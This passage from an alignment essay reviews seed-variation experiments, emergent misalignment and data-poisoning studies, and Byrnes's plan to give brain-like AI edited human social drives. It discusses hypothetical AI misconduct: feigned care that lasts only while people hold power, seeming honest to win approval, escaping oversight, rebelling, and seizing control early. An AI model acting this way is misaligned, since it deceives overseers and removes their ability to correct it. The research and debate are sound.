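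Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and repeated the training 100 times with different seeds. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

The cause, which few people would think of, was that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either channel and score the same in training. In a version with plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and preferring green lines, though many had no strong preference.

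The researchers then trained 512 agents to seek a white line, which appears in all three channels. They found several outliers. One agent, for instance, was the only one of the 512 that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 has some such peculiarity, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)^n

| Training runs | Chance of seeing at least one such outlier |
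|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used ten random seeds, which is enough to show what their method usually does but far too few to rule out a rare failure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that nobody could afford hundreds of runs of a leading AI model.

The seed in these experiments determined both the network's starting state and which mazes it saw. Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare the starting state to genes and the mazes to the environment. But all the agents had the same reward function, so they are closer to identical twins. Part of the spread came from small differences in experience, which a designer could remove by showing every agent the same mazes.

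Pope wrote that a technique that gives an AI human-compatible values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution. Training doesn't adapt to defeat the technique, as a hacker would, so there is reason to expect further improvement. But a developer who used such a technique and deployed copies of one AI everywhere would still take a 1% risk that every copy is bad. Testing several training runs and discarding the bad ones helps only if the tests include situations in which the runs differ, and all the capable maze agents looked fine in training.

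### Language models

Researchers rarely repeat a language model's training because doing so is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures on harmful behaviour in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They took two small models that already had general training and trained them further on ordinary questions and answers, with five random seeds for each combination of model and data. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

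In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests (about 321) and another produced one that fulfilled 82% (about 361). Part of the gap comes from chance in how a model generates each answer. Further training made the models substantially more harmful in every combination, even though the data were innocuous.

The content of the data mattered more than the seed. When the researchers trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it became much less harmful than when they used answers written by people. This supports Pope's view that data shape a mind more than the details of training do. But five seeds are too few to detect a failure that happens once in 500 runs, and willingness to fulfil unsafe requests is a crude measure of values.

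Seeds also affect what models can do. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. The measure was accuracy, not values, but with either one, a researcher who trains each of two recipes only once may mistake luck for an improvement.

Other experiments varied the data or the training schedule. Many concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that changes to the learning schedule made little difference to how misaligned a model became, and that how well the model had learned the harmful data mattered more.

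The kind of training data also affects how a model changes internally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares models that became misaligned after training on different data. Those trained on bad advice in similar formats changed in similar ways, but those trained on insecure code changed differently. Suppressing the internal pattern found in a code-trained model made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. Models can therefore misbehave in similar ways for different internal reasons.

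Early training data can matter too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes four models in an artificial setting that differed only in how much misaligned material their early training included. More of this material led to wider misalignment later when the task was hard, but made little difference when it was easy. However, some of the effects in this research may be superficial. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and may partly reflect features of the data sets and tests.

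Deliberate choices by designers can have large effects. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. That drop is several times the biggest gap between seeds in the study by Fraser and colleagues, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a study of more than 300,000 queries in which models from four companies prioritised values differently. Those companies use different recipes, so the study doesn't measure how much models trained with the same recipe vary.

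A designer who decides exactly what an AI learns from can still misjudge what it will learn. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing poisoned data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect.

### How far the results apply to brain-like AI

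These numbers can't be used to estimate how much the values of brain-like AIs would vary. The one-in-500 outlier is specific to colour channels and toy mazes, and the gap of nine percentage points is specific to small language models and one set of requests. None of these systems had anything like human social drives. Whether language models are relevant at all depends on whether Pope or Byrnes is right about how closely such models resemble the brain. If Byrnes is right, the models may be consistent because they all imitate human text, and AIs that learned mainly from their own drives could vary more.

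If the mouse in the mazes kept learning, it would find no reward in the empty corner and would eventually start looking for the cheese. A brain-like AI could correct some wrong goals in the same way, provided its reward function was right and it had not already done something irreversible.

The simulated mice went wrong because two goals earned the same reward throughout training. When this happens, the reward alone cannot determine which goal any learner, including a brain-like one, acquires. The outcome then depends on the learner's built-in tendencies, small details of its experience, or chance.

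For a powerful AI, the two goals might be caring about people and treating them well only while they can retaliate. Both would earn the same reward in any training environment where people hold the power. The CoinRun results suggest a remedy, since adding a few levels that separated the coin from the end of the course changed what most agents learned. But those researchers knew which two goals to separate, and they could move the coin. Designers of a powerful AI would have to think of the distinction in advance and create convincing situations in which people had no power over the AI.

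## Byrnes's proposal to give an AI edited human social drives

When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, designers can add situations in which they earn different rewards, or they can rewrite the reward function so that it rewards only one of them. Byrnes concentrates on the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that a laboratory has worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built an AI that works the same way. The AI pursues its rewards ruthlessly, rival groups are probably only months behind, and the programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write.

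Byrnes would start from the human social drives and edit them. People's drives differ in strength, and he hopes to use those differences to learn which settings of the drives produce which kinds of character. Designers could then keep the drives that make people kind, remove those that make them cruel, and aim for one temperament instead of the human average. This works only if the drives can be separated and the chosen settings have roughly the same effect in an AI as in a person.

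### Four rewards from one circuit

The circuit that made Tom uncomfortable when Ana cried can produce several kinds of reward. *Social drives 1* sorts them by whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their distress feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
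| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their distress feels good and their pleasure feels bad | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Tom's discomfort when Ana fell was what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, a term that covers displeasure as well as pleasure. If he helps her up and she smiles at him, the same circuit responds to her pleasure, which is now about him. He therefore learns to want her good opinion as well as her happiness.

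Thoughts alone can trigger these rewards. In Byrnes's example, genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider that someone mentions. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could end the displeasure by closing their eyes. He proposes that predictors in the brain learn to trigger the same displeasure whenever a person believes a spider is near. In the same way, it hurts to hear that a distant friend is ill. An AI without such predictors might care only about the people in front of its cameras.

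### How approval turns into principle

Imagined praise is a weaker reward than real praise, but it is always available. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person may briefly picture how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks pride consists of this.

The habit also affects which of their own wishes people identify with. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoor life, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire learning. She will use willpower, and perhaps even therapy, to strengthen whichever wish she identifies with. So someone who grows up admiring honest people can become an adult who would be ashamed to lie.

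Of the drives Byrnes discusses, Approval Reward is the most open to the objection from human diversity. It can lead people to be honest, ruthless, clean, scruffy or good at skateboarding, depending on whom they admire. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds. Byrnes calls the result "under-determined and unpredictable". He would still give this drive to an AI, because he thinks an AI with sympathy alone would be dangerous.

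### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

Sympathy Reward responds to how people feel, which can conflict with what they want. It gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to force him into a machine that feeds him pleasant illusions. Byrnes thinks it helped motivate lobotomies. Approval Reward usually prevents such acts, because people take pride in respecting one another's wishes. A powerful AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure.

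Byrnes argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must be right. If it is extremely strong, it overwhelms everything else, and if it is extremely weak, it does nothing. An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose an AI weighs each unit of human happiness by s. Helping someone who asks creates 10 units and takes effort worth 2. Secretly drugging someone also creates 10 units, but violates a principle worth 6 to the AI:

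it helps if 10s > 2, so s must be above 0.2

it refuses to drug anyone if 10s < 6, so s must be below 0.6

Any setting between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the right behaviour in both cases. But if the AI finds a way to drug 100 people at once, the plan creates 1,000 units of happiness. If breaking the principle still counts for only 6 units against the plan, the AI refuses only when the setting is below 0.006, and at that setting it would no longer help anyone who asked. Settings between 0.2 and 0.6 work again if drugging 100 people feels 100 times as bad to the AI as drugging one. Byrnes's argument shows that a good balance exists for a given choice, but one setting may not be right for every choice a powerful AI could face. He accepts that nobody knows the right setting.

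His pessimistic side also worries that an AI that respected social norms but wanted maximum pleasure might slowly change the norms until people accepted its plan. His optimistic side answers that the AI's principles need not be short-sighted. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could notice the drift it was causing and disapprove. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that an AI's restraints need not resemble ours, but he concedes that his view doesn't settle all such worries about loopholes either.

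### Removing spite

The simplest way to remove the two hostile rewards is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting permanently on the friendly side. Byrnes thinks an AI could do without those rewards. For example, sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough for it to stand up to bullies.

Byrnes thinks the friendly and hostile halves are separable because he expects them to work like hunger and fullness. One group of cells in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry, and a neighbouring group is active when it is full. Each group inhibits the other and has its own further effects. Hunger raises pain tolerance, for instance, while fullness raises sex drive. If "friend" and "enemy" also have their own groups of cells, a designer could copy one group and leave out the other. But this is an analogy, and Byrnes says he knows of nobody who has found the cells yet.

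In Byrnes's theory, people recognise what others feel by using predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AI built with no spite at all might fail to recognise it in people. He therefore considers giving an AI a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding another way to teach it what human emotions are.

Readers have questioned whether the setting is this simple. In comments on *Social drives 1*, one reader pointed out that people can admire a rival they dislike, feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, or feel threatened by a friend's success. Byrnes suggested in another exchange that the same person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on what we are paying attention to, and that we can switch rapidly between the two. This may answer the objection, since a soldier's wound might bring out one response and his uniform the other.

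Another reader expects that whatever makes an agent cooperate with allies will tend to make it hostile to rivals, and that more capable systems will increasingly resist attempts to separate the two. Part of Byrnes's own theory gives this some support. Asked why people punish those who break harmless rules, he began with two sisters, Alice, who wants pizza for dinner, and Beth, who is pressing their parents to choose sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry. From such episodes, he says, everyone learns that anger at something signals love of its opposite, so people who want to seem devoted to honesty can get angry at liars. If this is right, human norms depend partly on the hostile drives he would remove. An AI without those drives might be honest itself but do little to discourage dishonesty in other AIs.

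Byrnes thinks separate drives underlie love, play and loneliness, and he sees no use for those drives in AI safety either. But he concedes that if one AI came to control the future, whatever it didn't value might disappear for good, perhaps including laughter and love.

### The easy argument and the hard argument

What Byrnes calls the easy argument for safety is that the AI will turn out as people do. Each edit to its human social drives weakens that argument, because it makes human experience a worse guide to the AI. Byrnes rejects the argument even for an AI that nobody has deliberately edited, partly because its designers might at best understand the 20% of the social circuitry that produces 80% of social behaviour.

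The missing circuitry could matter a great deal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the objection that an AI inspired by the brain may be less safe than an exact copy, because it may lack the original's safeguards. Jilk and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, answer that it will probably be hard to prove anything about any kind of general AI. That is a reasonable reply to someone who prefers another design because it might come with a proof of safety, but it doesn't make a partial copy of the brain any safer.

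Greater intelligence could also change the AI's motives. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. His examples are two brilliant scholars, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was thoroughly good as far as he can tell, and the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers contemptible. Even if the most intelligent people were reliably kinder, he would hesitate to assume that the trend continued far beyond the human range.

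That leaves the hard argument, which requires a theory of how drives and experiences produce values. Byrnes thinks that testing the AI in simulated worlds and inspecting its thoughts would add useful evidence but probably couldn't replace such a theory.

Human diversity is a problem for the easy argument, but it also provides evidence for the hard one, because differences between people can show what a slightly stronger drive does. In 2026, Byrnes described his next project as explaining the known differences in human personality by differences in the strength of innate drives. For instance, he wants to know why some people sincerely seek the truth while others say whatever their listeners want to hear. In the comparison with AI, the genes that set a person's drives correspond to the source code, and the adult's character corresponds to the trained AI.

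The project may not succeed. One reader warned Byrnes that research connecting personality to genes and brain circuits is sparse and scattered, so he might find nothing useful. Drives can also shape character through experiences that an AI won't have. Byrnes thinks some people are born prone to social trauma and carry the memory of one bad episode into adulthood, but that in a different family some other episode would have hurt them just as much. An AI with the same disposition would not grow up with classmates who might humiliate it. Designers therefore need to know how drives lead to an adult's character, not just which drives go with which characters.

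A very strong drive can also backfire, as when someone who finds other people's distress unbearable learns to look away. Byrnes compares such distress to litter in a park. Someone bothered by one piece of litter may pick it up, but someone faced with a skip's worth of it will go to another part of the park. He made the comparison after a reader described a childhood of intense emotion followed by an adulthood with almost no concern for others. That person might look much like someone who never felt others' distress, although the causes are opposite. A designer who responded to an AI's indifference by strengthening its sympathy could make it more indifferent.

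### Raising the AI

Jilk and colleagues suggest raising a brain-like AI in a loving human family, after its designers have worked out the human social drives and installed them. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* also recommends rearing an AI much like a child, and argues that no formula for reward could capture human interests. Byrnes could reply that a reward function doesn't have to list everything people care about, since innate drives contain no description of Ana or of justice, and people still come to care about both.

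Byrnes thinks that a family upbringing would probably work if the drives were right, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical. The main problem is speed. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain, it could have 20 years of experience in about a week:

20 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 7.3 days

Suppose the AI's upbringing also required 5,000 hours of live conversation. That would take 208 days, even without breaks. Ten copies could cut this to about 21 days by each talking to a different person and then pooling what they had learned. But a rival who skipped the conversations would still finish first, and developers may need to repeat the whole process many times.

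He would therefore rely mostly on video, which can play at any speed. He believes children learn their culture more by watching people than by being taught, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that deliberate teaching is rare in most societies. One reader objected that babies learn much better from interaction than from watching, and suggested building a simulated family that runs as fast as the AI does.

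People could also label the videos to show which characters are happy and which deserve admiration. The AI might then get a reward whenever it paid attention to a happy character. This resembles the experiment that USC Dornsife reported, in which people came to care more about someone whose joy the experimenters had linked to a reward, though those participants already had human social drives. Byrnes acknowledges that characters on a screen can't approve or disapprove of the viewer, so the AI would still need some live conversation to develop Approval Reward.

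No matter how the AI grows up, it will keep learning afterwards, and Byrnes expects the effect of its early training to wear off unless the AI first does something irreversible or locks in its early values. For example, if it seized control of something important in its first month, it would be acting on the values it had learned in training. He therefore thinks early training is well worth designing carefully.

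Designers must also decide whether to keep correcting the AI. Suppose people label its statements as honest or dishonest, and from those labels it learns to feel good or bad about what it says. If the labelling continues for ever, new technology will eventually create situations in which people label badly, and the AI will learn their mistakes. If the labelling stops, the AI will keep learning about the world, and its old reactions may no longer fit its new concepts. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. He points out that human societies face the same choice, and leans towards continued correction.

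He leans the same way on whether to fix certain values permanently. An AI that could never revise its belief that torture is wrong would be more predictable, but it might be brittle and unable to learn from moral progress. But an AI that remains open to correction can also be swayed by the kinds of influence that make people's values diverge.

### Copying one temperament

In 2026, Byrnes proposed an AI he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would try to work out how the world can protect itself from dangerous AIs, and would tell people its conclusions, even unwelcome ones. It would have access to every book and website but would only talk, leaving people to decide what to do. Byrnes is partly describing himself, and admits that familiarity may explain why he likes the idea.

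The AI would have to take pride in honesty. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine expert. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and heroes admire wine experts, so he becomes one to win their approval. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine, so he comes to admire people who know a lot about it, and then feels proud to be like them.

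Byrnes thinks people's tendency to feel that others share their enthusiasms may also contribute to the desire-first route. He describes an eight-year-old who begs Byrnes to watch him beat the boss in a video game. Byrnes tells him twice that he doesn't care, but the boy still beams when Byrnes gives in and watches. If the boy's pleasure depended on a mistaken belief about Byrnes, an intelligent AI would soon correct the mistake and lose the pleasure. Byrnes now suspects that the cause is interference between thoughts, which might survive in a more intelligent mind, but he is unsure of the details.

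On the desire-first route, designers would make the AI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. That alone wouldn't make it safe, since any capable agent wants to understand its surroundings. But the AI might then admire people who think and explain clearly, want to be like them, and feel ashamed to mislead anyone. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way.

Byrnes distrusts the person-first route because it could easily teach the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI is trained to seek the approval of a man called Hugh, who approves of 1,000 answers, of which 990 are honest and 10 only seem honest. Being honest would earn the AI 990 of those rewards, but seeming honest to Hugh would earn it all 1,000. Like the mouse that learned to run to the corner where the cheese always was, the AI can get its rewards by learning the wrong goal. Byrnes also expects the AI to learn the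 wrong lesson first, because Hugh reacts immediately to how it comes across. Stopping the training early to preserve good motives is therefore risky.

The desire-first route is Byrnes's most direct answer to the problem of human diversity. It makes an AI's principles depend less on whom the AI happens to admire, as they do on the person-first route, and more on its reward function, which the designer writes and every copy shares. But a love of understanding doesn't determine what someone will conclude, and as Byrnes says, plenty of people share his temperament and disagree with him. He hopes that an AI that wants truth more than any person does, and is better at finding it, would make fewer mistakes.

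### Choosing whose approval counts

Byrnes would still have the AI want approval from real people. The AI needs someone to share its ideas with, and he thinks that wanting people's approval also encourages good traits, such as respect for democratic fairness. Designers could choose whose approval it wanted by identifying those people with ordinary image-recognition software. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes says he once thought we most want approval from people we admire, but now thinks we want it from people whose dealings with us feel important, so a boss's praise can matter more than praise from a neighbour we like more. Designers might be able to set this feeling of importance directly, which parents can't do when their teenager starts to idolise the wrong person.

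But this lets designers decide only whose approval the AI seeks. Hugh might approve of the AI for its honesty, its charm or its habit of agreeing with him. Byrnes also notes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers, partly because they choose their company and partly because others want to please them. He considers himself frank, but says he feels an unusually strong urge to impress famous people he admires. Hugh may feel the same urge with a brilliant AI, which would make his approval a poor check on its behaviour.

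### Doubts about the proposal

Byrnes writes of his favourite plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail," but the alternatives seem worse to him. An obedient assistant would probably tell people what they wanted to hear. An AI that acted independently could protect the world more effectively, but people might have no chance to correct its idea of a good future. The nerd in Byrnes's plan could also start acting independently if it cared so much about the future that it escaped to solve the problem itself. If it cared too little, it would do the job badly. Byrnes tentatively thinks there is a workable level of caring in between, because some people seem to have it. Even if the AI worked perfectly, people might not believe its warnings.

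He also worries that the mechanism is too roundabout. Nobody who knew only about computers would try to make an AI honest by combining a love of understanding with a wish for approval and hoping the two interacted in the right way. He partly doubts that this arrangement would survive new technology, great power and the AI's ability to rewrite itself, but he also hopes that it is one example of a simpler general principle that researchers haven't yet found.

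Two readers doubted that human drives work the way Byrnes thinks. One suspected that even truth-seeking people choose their subjects by unconsciously calculating status, and asked how an AI without that motive would decide what to investigate. Byrnes answered that it should have some long-term goals as well as curiosity and principles. He thinks status is too abstract for genes to specify as a goal, and points to people who defend a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Byrnes had also claimed that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. The other reader suggested that such confidence may include a faint expectation that others will eventually agree, in which case the AI's honesty could depend on hopes of approval. The same reader also worried that an AI's sympathy might fade steeply with distance, so that it served one nation and gave little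 weight to everyone else.

One commenter proposed making AIs risk-averse, an idea William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have written about. Such AIs would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. If this worked whatever else the AIs wanted, even a wide spread in their values might do little harm. Byrnes objected that payments influence an AI only while people control its resources. He also described an AI that must choose between rebelling, with a 50% chance of success, and giving honest advice about how to prevent a disaster that would destroy it too. If people are less than 50% likely to follow the advice, honesty is the riskier choice. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a real flaw, but thought people could avoid it by letting the AI carry out its plans without their approval. Byrnes replied that people would then have released an AI they couldn't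 control.

Even a reliable recipe would affect only the AIs of developers who used it. One company can give all copies of its AI the same drives, but another may choose different ones, and Byrnes expects competition to favour selfish, ruthless AIs over generous ones. He also reports that most people now trying to build brain-like AI dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to avoid. The range of values among future AIs may therefore depend more on how many groups write reward functions, and how carefully, than on differences between copies of the same design.
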